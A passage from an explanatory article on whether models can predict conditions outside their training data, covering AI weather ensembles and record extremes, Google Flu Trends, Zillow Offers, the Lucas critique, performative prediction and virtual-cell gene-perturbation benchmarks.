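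| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind (metres per second) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For temperature, the better model depends on the reference. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test with a common reference, in which HRES did better, but that reference was ECMWF's analysis. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records regardless of the reference. This part of the original finding is better supported, though selecting only the records that occurred can still affect the comparison.

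### Ensembles and the chance of a record

Forecasters can judge whether a record is possible by using an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of likely outcomes. ECMWF runs its physics-based model 50 times with small variations. Newer AI models also produce ensembles, and their developers train them to predict the range of outcomes as well as the average.

Wessel and colleagues compared how well ECMWF's ensemble and two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, forecast record heat over land in 2022. They also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical correction based on its past errors.

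| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement over ECMWF in the probability of a record, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 39–45% | – |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The percentages of missed records cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. The last column uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurs, 0 if it doesn't).

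ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble was too narrow, especially on the warm side, and statistical correction prevented most of its complete misses. Its high miss rate therefore does not show that physics-based models cannot anticipate record heat. The AI ensembles still gave better probabilities than the corrected ECMWF ensemble. They also did better when Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where 50–52% of records were above every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF.

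The results also depended on the reference dataset. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Measured against ECMWF's analysis, the AI ensembles clearly beat ECMWF's forecasts. Measured against ERA5, ECMWF gave better probabilities of a record three days ahead, but the AI ensembles did better at three and a half days. The station results are therefore valuable, because the AI models were not trained directly on those measurements.

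Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind up to ten days ahead. They measured how far each event went beyond the old record in units of the usual year-to-year variation in that month's extreme. Their main score penalises both missed records and false alarms. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI ensembles' two-day forecasts scored 18–34% better than ECMWF's for temperatures beyond the old heat record, and 55–62% better for temperatures at least two units beyond it. For cold, they scored 34–41% better beyond the old record and 20–42% better at least two units beyond it.

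The AI models did less well on wind. In two-day forecasts of winds beyond the old record, three AI ensembles were 16–19% better than ECMWF's ensemble, but a small version of GenCast was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts of winds at least two units beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 5% worse than ECMWF's ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat ECMWF's ensemble in every wind test scored against ERA5.

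The AI models' large lead on extreme heat is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 combinations of place and time were at least two units beyond the old record, and some may have belonged to the same heatwave. ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it appeared in ERA5, so the AI models gained mainly from fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than ECMWF, although testing only on records favours models that predict them too often. For equally extreme cold, all four AI ensembles did better than ECMWF on the events that occurred.

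Making several forecasts with an older AI model is not enough to get these benefits. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) made ensembles of 50 forecasts by slightly altering the starting conditions of GraphCast, FuXi and a third model. This narrowed the gap, but ECMWF's ensemble and an AI model trained to predict a range of outcomes still did better.

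In their November 2026 review of 73 studies, Messori and colleagues still favour physics-based models for record-breaking events. But they excluded preprints, and almost all the tests they found on such events used AI models that predict a single value. The newer comparisons of ensembles are better evidence for record heat, and AI does better in them. The case for physics-based models is stronger for extreme wind than for record heat.

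### Dubai's rain and learning from other regions

The success of AI ensembles on record heat is consistent with the cyclone experiment. Most AI weather models train on the whole globe, so a temperature that is unprecedented in one place and month may be common elsewhere in their training data, and predicting it may not require extrapolation. The deleted cyclones had no close equivalent anywhere in the training data.

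A storm over the United Arab Emirates on 16 April 2024 brought 144 mm of rain to Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, average rainfall over a 100 km square around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours. The maximum for that area in the training data was 33 mm.

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm of rain five days ahead. FuXi predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead, but 44 mm one day ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event quite accurately.

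The AI models could have learned from weaker storms near Dubai or from equally strong storms elsewhere. Sun and colleagues call learning from other regions "translocation". The training data contained many storms of the same type at similar northern latitudes with at least as much rain.

To test this explanation, the researchers changed the data for similar storms outside the Dubai area so that none had more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. They left the Dubai data unchanged and trained GraphCast further on the altered set. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm, even though it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly and its general accuracy hardly changed.

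This is strong evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns about storms elsewhere to Dubai. But unlike in the cyclone experiment, Sun and colleagues taught the model false rainfall totals for strong storms instead of removing those storms, so the result does not show what GraphCast would have predicted without any such examples.

AI models can also underpredict extreme rain when their training data includes a stronger storm. GraphCast's training data included a storm with 126 mm of rain in 12 hours, but when Sun and colleagues tested it on five later storms of the same type with about 90 to 100 mm, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. One reason is that training discourages sharp peaks. A model that predicts heavy rain slightly in the wrong place is penalized both where it forecast the rain and where the rain fell, so a smoother forecast can score better.

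There is also some evidence that AI can generate storms beyond its training range. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model trained without the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the initial rainfall of each missing storm and an instruction to produce an extreme one, StormGen generated many storms with more extreme combinations than any in its training data. It may have combined long durations and heavy rainfall learned from different storms. That would still be useful for estimating flood risk, but it is easier than predicting a kind of intensity that has no examples in the training data.

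### AI models in a warmer climate

Climate emulators are AI models meant to simulate decades instead of days. They run much faster than physics-based climate models, so researchers could simulate the same period many times and estimate how often rare events occur.

The cyclone experiment raises a doubt about this use. If an emulator can't learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones, running it for thousands of years won't provide reliable information about storms missing from its training data. Sun and colleagues call this speculation because they tested a weather model, not a climate emulator.

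Other evidence from weather models is mixed. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) used a physics-based simulation as the reference for AI forecasts of the storm that hit California's Oroville Dam in 2017, including a version of it in a warmer future. Within 24 hours, two AI models had lost almost all of the difference that the warmer climate should have made. But Sun and colleagues cite other work in which AI weather models' short-term forecasts stayed fairly accurate under climate change.

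A short weather forecast is also an easier test than a climate simulation because its starting conditions already include the extra warmth. A climate emulator must predict how the atmosphere responds over decades to a cause such as more carbon dioxide. The historical record contains only one path of rising greenhouse gases, and many other things changed at the same time. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes what AI would need to predict such responses consistently as an open question.

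One possible remedy is to train emulators on physics-based simulations of warmer climates. The training data would then include the new conditions, but the emulators could also learn the simulations' errors. Messori and colleagues describe this approach as largely untested for weather beyond the historical record.

Learning from other regions might also help, because a city that warms may come to resemble a hotter place already in the training data. The world's hottest places have no hotter counterpart, so a model trained only on past weather would have to extrapolate as they warm.

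## Flu estimates and house prices when people's behaviour changed

People change what they search for, buy and sell when conditions change, and sometimes because of a forecast, whereas a storm develops the same way whether or not anybody forecasts it. A model that learns from records of human behaviour can therefore fail even if nothing physical has changed.

### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but its figures come out one or two weeks late. In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the same share from web searches with a delay of about a day.

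Google's engineers used an automatic procedure to choose the search terms. For each of the 50 million most common searches in the United States, it measured how closely the weekly frequency had followed the CDC's figures in nine regions. The engineers then added together the best-matching searches and found that the top 45 gave the best fit on held-out data. The final model was

logit I(t) = α · logit Q(t) + ε, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

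Here I(t) is the share of doctor visits in week t that are for flu-like illness, Q(t) is the share of searches that use one of the 45 terms, α is a number learned from the data and ε is the error. On 42 later weeks that the engineers had set aside, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

The fitting data covered 128 weeks in each region but only four winters, and the later weeks added one more. Among 50 million searches, many will match the flu because they rise every winter. Searches about high school basketball were among the 100 best matches, though not among the 45 the model used.

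In spring 2009 a new H1N1 flu virus spread through the United States. Google's flu estimates were far too low, although its developers had warned that worried but healthy people might search more in a pandemic and push the estimates up. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the estimates with the CDC's figures. The table gives the national results, using the estimates Google published at the time.

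| Outbreak | Peak week, CDC | Peak week, Google | Total above normal, CDC | Total above normal, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Autumn 2009 (updated model) | 7.7% | 7.1% | 59.2 | 43.8 |
| Winter 2012–13 (updated model) | 6.1% | 10.6% | 27.3 | 73.2 |

The last two columns add up the percentage points by which each week of the outbreak exceeded the normal level. By this measure, Google's model picked up only 3% of the first wave.

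Even so, the squared correlation between the two series was 0.91 that spring and 0.90 in the winter of 2012–13, when Google's total was nearly three times too high. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so an estimate that was always a tenth of the true figure would still correlate perfectly with it. Olson and colleagues recommend also checking when an outbreak starts, when it peaks and how large it is.

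*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by researchers at Google and the CDC, examined how people's searches had changed. Complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, accounted for 48% of the searches in the original model. Before the pandemic, searches for "symptoms of pneumonia" had closely followed the number of doctor visits. During the pandemic, there were far fewer of these searches than the number of visits would have suggested, while searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed visits closely. The outbreak had also begun in spring, and people may use different search terms when they fall ill outside winter.

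In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one fitted partly to the first wave, which used about 160 search terms, mostly about flu symptoms. The new model's estimates for the first wave had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.29 for the old model's. Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense media attention, which may partly explain why their figure for the old model is so much lower than Olson's. Because the new model had trained on the first wave, the 0.95 is not evidence that it would have detected the outbreak. Its estimates for the autumn wave are a better test, and they were fairly good nationally.

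The new model then ran largely unchanged for four years. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Alarming news coverage may have prompted extra searches in the winter of 2012–13, but it can't explain errors that began more than a year earlier.

A likelier cause is that Google had changed its search engine. It reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or a cough. Both changes could increase flu searches even if the number of sick people stayed the same. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors, which fits this explanation. Google never published the full list of search terms the model used, so outsiders could not confirm that the changes caused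 the errors.

A simple projection from the CDC's own delayed figures and the time of year was more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Its average error over this period was 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google's model. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches contained useful information. Google discontinued the service in August 2015, according to *Evaluating Google, Twitter, and Wikipedia as Tools for Influenza Surveillance*.

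### Zillow Offers

The American property website Zillow took a greater risk with its model, because it relied on the model's estimates when spending its own money. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022) describes how the Zillow Offers business, which began in 2018, used a home-value algorithm to buy houses quickly and resell them later. To make a profit, Zillow had to predict what a house would sell for several months after the purchase.

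In mid-October 2021, Zillow stopped making new offers on homes for the rest of the year and blamed a shortage of labour. Two weeks later it was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). The next day it announced that it was closing its home-buying business and cutting a quarter of its staff.

Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought, presumably because it had already agreed to buy them. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The write-down comes to about $31,000 per home bought, or roughly 8% of the average price Zillow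 was asking from investors. An error of that size may not matter much to someone looking up a house online, but Zillow had made it while buying thousands of houses.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the forecasts. "The unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated," he said, according to Fortune (2021). The market had changed quickly. Fortune reported that in May 2021 sales of homes under $250,000 were level with the previous year, but in September they were down 23%.

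The forecasts were probably not the only cause. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* gives the business's need for capital as a second reason for closing it. Zillow also said that it couldn't resell homes quickly enough, so some sales it had expected in the third quarter slipped into the fourth. Zillow's managers decided how fast to buy, and they bought three homes for each one they sold. This put more money at risk if prices fell, and the delays in reselling meant that Zillow had to forecast prices further ahead. The write-down combines the losses from wrong forecasts with the losses from relying on them for so many homes, so it can't be used to determine how much each contributed.

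A company that buys houses in this way can also lose money with a model that is right on average. Suppose many houses are each worth $400,000, and the model values a third of them at $380,000, a third at $400,000 and a third at $420,000. If the company offers those amounts and owners know what their houses are worth, the owners offered $380,000 will refuse and the rest will accept, so the company will pay an average of $410,000. A test on past sales would not reveal this problem, because it would include the houses whose owners would have refused. But Zillow would have faced it from the start, so it doesn't explain the sudden losses of 2021.

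### The Lucas critique

Economists had identified a general reason for failures of this kind decades earlier. In the 1970s, they compared government policies using large statistical models fitted to past data on income, spending, investment and prices. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such comparisons were invalid, however well the models forecast the next few months.

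The equations in these models summarise people's decision rules, such as how much firms invest when machines get cheaper. People base these rules partly on what they expect to happen, and their expectations depend on the policy in force. A new policy therefore changes the equations that the models treat as fixed. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit that lowers the price of new machines. Suppose a machine costs $100, borrowing costs 14% a year and the machine loses 15% of its value each year. A firm that borrows $100 to buy one and sells it a year later repays $114 and gets $85 from the sale, so using the machine for a year costs $29.

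If the government introduces a permanent 10% credit, the firm pays $90 for the machine, or $102.60 with interest. A year later it gets only $76.50 back, because new machines are still cheap. Having the machine for the year costs the firm $26.10, $2.90 less than without the credit.

Suppose instead that the credit lasts one year at a time, and that in any year without it there is a one-in-five chance it will return the next year. A firm that buys during the credit pays $102.60 with interest, but sells the machine for only $85 because new machines are back at full price by then. In a year without the credit, buying is slightly worse than before, because the credit may return and lower the resale price.

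| What firms expect | Cost of a year's use without the credit | Cost with the credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credit is permanent | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| The credit comes and goes | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |

In Lucas's model, investment rises in proportion to the difference in the last column. An economist who treated the temporary credit as permanent would therefore predict less than a quarter of its true effect. Lucas expected this error to be somewhat smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

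The credit is 10% in both rows, and the firms have the same goal and machines. Only their expectations differ, and these do not appear in a table of past tax rates and investment. Whether a change in expectations counts as a structural change depends on which inputs the model includes, as with the rising fertiliser doses in the Midwest.

Economists disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. Keynesian economists tested whether people's reactions to new policies had caused the high unemployment and inflation of the 1970s, and mostly looked for other explanations. The size of the error depends on how much a policy changes people's expectations, and a small adjustment to a familiar tax may hardly change them.

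### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

People can also respond to the model's own predictions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative if they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. In their example, a bank charges higher interest to customers it considers likely to default, and the higher payments make default more likely.

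Suppose the true default rate for a group of borrowers is 6% plus 0.4 times the rate the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 6%, then 8.4% of them default. The bank retrains its model on that result and predicts 8.4%, and then 9.4% default. After more rounds, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 10%. The model's prediction now matches the bank's records, although the prediction itself causes four of those ten percentage points.

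Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ for the penalty for a wrong prediction. The settings θ* are stable if

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

This means no other settings would do better on the data that result from using θ*, so retraining returns the same model. A different model may still do better on the data that it would produce itself. If the bank predicted that nobody would default, the default rate would be 6%. The bank's average squared error would then be 0.06, compared with 0.09 at the stable point, and fewer people would default.

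Retraining works in this example because each round reduces the distance from the stable point to 0.4 times what it was. If people respond more strongly, the predictions may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts a traffic jam there, and crowd onto it whenever the app predicts clear traffic. Each prediction causes the opposite result, so an app retrained on the latest result switches between the two predictions forever.

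Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles at a unique stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, notes that this result is not guaranteed if any of these conditions fails. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a problem in which retraining does settle, but on the model with the highest error once the effects of using each model are counted.

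The theory also assumes that the same model would always produce the same data, so it covers how borrowers respond to a bank's model, but not a pandemic or a sudden fall in house prices that would have happened whichever model the bank used.

### Cases that people's choices leave out of the data

People's behaviour also determines which cases enter the data. A film website, for instance, has users' ratings only for the films they chose to watch, but it often has to decide whether to recommend films they haven't watched. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, no test using such data can show how good a model is across all users and films.

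The proof treats the ratings as a large table with one row per user, one column per film and most of the cells empty. Suppose k features of a film, such as its humour or violence, determine how much each person likes it. To work out how much one user cares about each of the k features, we need at least k ratings from that user. With fewer, many versions of the user's tastes fit the known ratings perfectly, but their predictions for the unknown ratings can differ by any amount. We can't find out which version is right by holding back some of the known ratings as a test.

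A few people rate many items, but most rate few, so this problem quickly affects most users. Nickel calculated how widespread it is, using numbers that match a well-known set of book ratings. If tastes depend on 10 features, 58.8% of users have enough ratings. The share falls to 11.3% for 20 features and 0.2% for 100.

Nickel also tested the idea on MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings, by building 100 complete tables that all fitted the known ratings almost exactly. Two of these tables differed on a typical missing rating by 23% to 49% of the full range, depending on the pair.

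The result depends on strong assumptions. It gives equal weight to every combination of user and film, including films the user would never consider watching. It also treats all the tables that fit the data as equally likely, and assumes nothing about people's tastes except the number of features. A website that only predicts ratings for the kinds of films its users already choose can still test its model in the usual way, as Nickel acknowledges. But someone planning a new policy often needs to know about cases that people have so far avoided, and a good score on the recorded cases is weak evidence about those.

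### Retraining, natural experiments and structural models

The most common response to changing behaviour is to retrain the model often. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) describes a flu model that keeps adjusting the weight it gives to each search term and uses recent flu figures. It was more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Other researchers found that correcting Google's estimates with data from the previous three weeks would have cut their errors by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13.

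Retraining can also help after a sudden break, as it did in the Toronto hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. But a model can learn from a break only once it has begun to affect the data, so this is evidence that retraining speeds recovery, not that it helps a model predict the break.

Retraining helps more when the outcomes are known sooner. Flu figures arrive within a week or two, but Zillow might wait months to find out what a house would sell for, and it bought thousands more houses in the meantime.

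Retraining also cannot show what an untried policy would do. Lucas pointed out that economic forecasters already adjusted their equations when recent errors were all in the same direction. This kept their short-term forecasts accurate, but they could not know how the equations would change under a different policy.

Natural experiments can provide some of that information. In a natural experiment, something other than people's own choices determines who is exposed to a policy, as when a tax credit applies on only one side of a state border. Comparing people who were exposed with similar people who weren't comes closer to measuring an intervention, do(X = x), than comparing people who made different choices.

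The result may still not apply to another policy. If the credit in the machine example were introduced without warning for a single year, it would lower the cost of using a machine from $29 to $17.60, a saving of $11.40. A permanent credit would save only $2.90. An economist who correctly measured the response to the one-year credit and used it to predict the effect of a permanent one would predict almost four times as much investment as the permanent credit would cause. A local experiment can also miss effects that appear only when a policy applies to everyone, such as a rise in the price of machines.

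Lucas proposed building structural models, which describe people's goals and expectations and derive their decision rules from them. In these models, the numbers that describe behaviour, θ, depend on the policy rule, λ, so the economist estimates the function θ(λ) instead of a fixed θ. In the table of machine costs, for example, the same reasoning about costs and resale prices gives the right answer for both kinds of credit.

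These models can predict the effects of a policy that has never been in force, but only if their account of people's goals and expectations is right. Lucas thought they could work when a government announces a clear rule and people understand it. He saw no way to predict how people would respond to a series of unannounced decisions, because neither the public nor the economist would know what to expect next. Even with the investment tax credit that the United States introduced in 1962, he thought economists might be unable to work out how long firms had expected it to last, because firms had never seen such a policy before.

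## Predicting what a cell does when a gene is switched off

Biologists can change one gene in a dish of cells and measure what happens to the others, whereas governments can rarely try a policy on half the country first. Because the experimenter chooses which gene to change, the data record interventions rather than choices that people happened to make. Researchers can therefore use the data to test directly whether a model can predict the result of an intervention that nobody has tried.

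In the usual experiment, Perturb-seq, researchers use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to turn a gene's activity down (a knockdown) or up. They alter different genes in different cells, then sequence the RNA in each cell to see how active thousands of genes are. They subtract the average activity in unaltered control cells to get the response, a list of changes with one entry per gene. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which can be paired in nearly 200 million ways, and the same change can have different effects in different types of cell. Laboratories can measure only a tiny share of these combinations, so researchers are building "virtual cell" models to predict the rest.

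In the easiest of three common tests, a model predicts the effect of altering two genes together when its training data show each one altered alone. In a harder test, it predicts the effect of altering a gene that the researchers did not alter in any training cell. In the hardest, it predicts the effect of altering a gene in a type of cell for which the training data contain no altered cells.

### A new pair of known genes

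*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced a neural network that uses known relationships between genes. The network outperformed the methods its developers compared it with, including a baseline that always predicted no change. Later developers built foundation models, which are large networks trained on millions of unaltered cells and then adapted to a particular task.

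*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models, GEARS and CPA. The first test used data from an experiment in which biologists raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in K562 leukaemia cells. The models trained on the data for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the remaining pairs.

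The baseline simply added the two known effects:

ŷ(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

Here y is the activity of every gene on a logarithmic scale. If altering A doubles a gene's activity and altering B triples it, the baseline predicts that altering both will increase it sixfold. The baseline uses no data on pairs, yet every deep model had a substantially larger error than it did.

Addition works well because most effects add up. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues examined 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, and the result differed clearly from the sum in only 5,035 of them. Biologists are often most interested in these exceptions, called genetic interactions, and the additive baseline can't predict any of them.

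The deep models were no better at finding interactions than a baseline that always predicted no change. That baseline differs most from the sum of the two known effects when that sum is large, so it amounts to a guess that large effects will partly cancel out. Such cancelling was the most common kind of interaction, and the deep models mostly predicted it too. They rarely predicted that two alterations would strengthen each other, and when they did, they were usually wrong.

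Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check the code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made their model's results worse, so the published comparison uses the original code.

### A gene nobody had altered

With an unfamiliar gene, there is no known effect to add. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used two baselines for this test. One predicted the average result of all the training experiments, whichever gene was altered. The other was a linear model:

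Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y holds the measured activity of each gene in each experiment, and b is the average. Each row of G describes a measured gene with ten numbers that summarise how its activity varied across the training experiments. Each row of P describes an altered gene in the same way, and W links G and P. The model is therefore based on the assumption that genes whose activity rises and falls together also have similar effects when altered.

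None of the deep models consistently beat either baseline. *Systema*, a study of ten data sets, also found that simple averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and the foundation model scGPT. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) found a simple method that did better than the leading deep models.

One version of the linear model consistently beat everything else. It took its descriptions of the altered genes from knockdown experiments in a different cell line. Descriptions that foundation models had learned from millions of mostly unaltered cells helped much less. Evidently, knowing a gene's effect in another kind of cell was more useful than knowing how genes vary without intervention. Predicting the effect of altering a gene in a new cell type can therefore be easier, if the gene has already been tested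 in another, than predicting the effect of altering an untested gene.

### How a useless prediction can score 0.99

Developers had often reported correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 between predicted and measured gene activity. A made-up cell with eight genes, A to H, shows how little such a score can mean.

In control cells, the genes' activity levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8. Researchers knock down another gene, X. The cell grows more slowly, as it does after most knockdowns, and G and H each fall by 1. B rises by 1, which happens only when X is knocked down. The other five genes don't change.

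| Prediction | Correlation with the measured levels | Correlation with the measured changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.98 | Undefined |
| G and H fall (the common response) | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| B rises (the effect specific to X) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| G and H rise (the common response backwards) | 0.96 | −0.84 |

The first column is nearly useless for judging predictions, because highly active genes stay highly active whatever the experimenter does. Even a prediction that gets the direction of change wrong scores 0.96.

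Correlating the changes gives the backwards prediction a low score, but the score still depends more on the common response than on the effect specific to X. If knocking down gene Y raised C instead of B, the prediction "G and H fall" would also score 0.84 for Y, though it contains no information specific to either gene. We have to compare a model's predictions with the average response to other knockdowns to find out whether it has learned anything about a particular gene.

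In real cells, too, many knockdowns cause a shared stress response, in which the cell grows less and turns on stress genes, according to *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026). In *The Delta Gap*, Gao (2026) tested GEARS on 509 genes that it had not trained on. Its predicted activity levels correlated with the measured levels at 0.977, but its predicted changes in activity correlated with the measured changes at only 0.076. Predicting the average training response every time gave a correlation of 0.267 for the changes.

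Gao then retrained GEARS to match the changes as well as the levels, which raised the correlation to 0.179. Gao also blended in the measured responses of the training genes with the most similar predictions, which raised it to 0.217, still below the score of the average response. To estimate an upper limit, Gao used the true answers to pick the most similar training genes, and the average response of those genes scored 0.592. The training data therefore contained much useful information about the new genes, but the model could not identify which training genes to use.

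### The dispute over metrics

Defenders of deep learning replied that the metrics were also unfair to good models. If a metric gives almost the same score to the average response and to a second run of the real experiment, even a perfect model could hardly beat the average on it. *AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 reply that proposed checking each metric with a negative control, which should score badly, and a positive control, which should score well. Deep models can outperform uninformative baselines on metrics chosen for their ability to detect gene-specific effects.

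The choice of genes to score matters too. Huber, Anders and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) pointed out in a talk that when a score includes all genes, random noise can hide the signal. Scoring only the genes that changed most removes much of the noise, but it doesn't penalize a model for predicting changes in genes that stayed the same.

Some metrics cannot detect that a model has predicted changes in the wrong genes. Huang and colleagues shuffled the measured changes among the genes and found that the scores on two popular distance measures stayed the same, because these measures only compare how many changes there are of each size. For the made-up cell, a prediction that A and C fall and F rises would get a perfect score on both measures.

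The reply weakens the claim that deep models have learned nothing, but beating an uninformative baseline doesn't show that a deep model is better than a good linear one or accurate enough to replace an experiment. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concluded that "the jury is still out" and that the right metric depends on what the predictions are for.

Huang and colleagues scored models by how often they predicted the right direction of change for the genes that responded most, then subtracted the score of the average training response to measure gene-specific skill. On RPE1, a retinal cell line, their best simple model was right 2.31 percentage points more often than the average response (95% interval 1.45 to 3.18). It gained nothing on K562, and the result on a third data set was inconclusive. So a model can predict something specific about a gene it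 has no experiments on, though the one clear gain in this test was small.

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including three baselines, on new genes, gene pairs, cell lines, donors and drugs. It grouped the new pairs by how many of the two genes appeared in the training experiments. Among the genes that responded most strongly, the models got the direction of change wrong as follows.

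| Genes in the pair that appear in training | Wrong direction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 36% |
| One | 29% |
| Both | 23% |

Even when both genes had appeared in the training data, every model's list of the 50 most affected genes overlapped with the real list by less than 20% on average. The deep models do better when their training data includes the individual genes in a pair, but a biologist who used their lists to choose genes for further study would mostly choose the wrong ones.

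For drugs, two models predicted the right direction of change for about 81% of the affected genes, but their predicted responses were less than 30% as large as the real ones. A model can have a low average error despite this, because predictions close to zero avoid large mistakes. When Mao and colleagues picked test genes whose proteins were unlike any in training, the average error fell by about 10%, but the overlap between the predicted and real lists of affected genes also fell, by 23%.

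### Cell types with no altered cells

Many cells that matter in medicine are hard or impossible to experiment on because they are rare or do not grow outside the body. Predicting their responses from experiments on other cells would therefore be especially useful.

Mao and colleagues tested this by holding out cancer cell lines, first at random and then by choosing lines whose unaltered cells were unlike those in training. In one comparison, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 3% lower for the dissimilar lines than for the random ones, but the overlap in the 50 most affected genes was 21% lower. As in the made-up cell, the correlation mostly measured the part of the response that cells share.

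The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, moved its public Virtual Cell Challenge to this harder task in 2026. The 2025 contest had supplied data on altered stem cells for training and asked entrants to predict the effects of altering other genes in the same kind of cell. In *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the institute acknowledged that models did not yet consistently outperform simple methods. For the second contest, the organisers knocked down genes in six cell lines and kept all the results secret (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). They gave entrants only a list of genes and data on unaltered cells from each line, though entrants could train on any other data.

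The score averages six metrics, each scaled so that the average response to the 300 listed knockdowns (the negative control) scores 0 and a repeat of the real experiment (the positive control) scores 1. The sequencing company Illumina won with 0.4399, followed by FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, with 0.3348, and the drug company Xaira with 0.3263, according to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). The winning score was a little under halfway between the two controls.

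The cell lines were new to the entrants, but public data sets on two other cell lines already included 298 of the 300 knockdowns. The leading teams took measured responses from other cells and adjusted them to the new lines. Even Xaira, which had trained a foundation model on more than 37 million cells, combined the model's output with existing experiments and then corrected it statistically. AI weather models similarly drew on storms from other regions when they forecast Dubai's record rain.

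This approach works for the shared part of a response and much less well for the rest. DeepTech reports that Arc compared the predicted effects of the same knockdown in different cell lines. The predictions of the ten leading models in the validation round had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 across cell lines, but the measured similarity was only 0.55. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that the models did not yet add much to a direct measurement from another cell line.

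The models also predicted too many changes. A typical knockdown in the validation lines significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. In the final round, scores were clearly lower on a brain-tumour cell line where knockdowns affected about 100 genes, three or four times as many as in the other two lines.

### A month of work by AI agents

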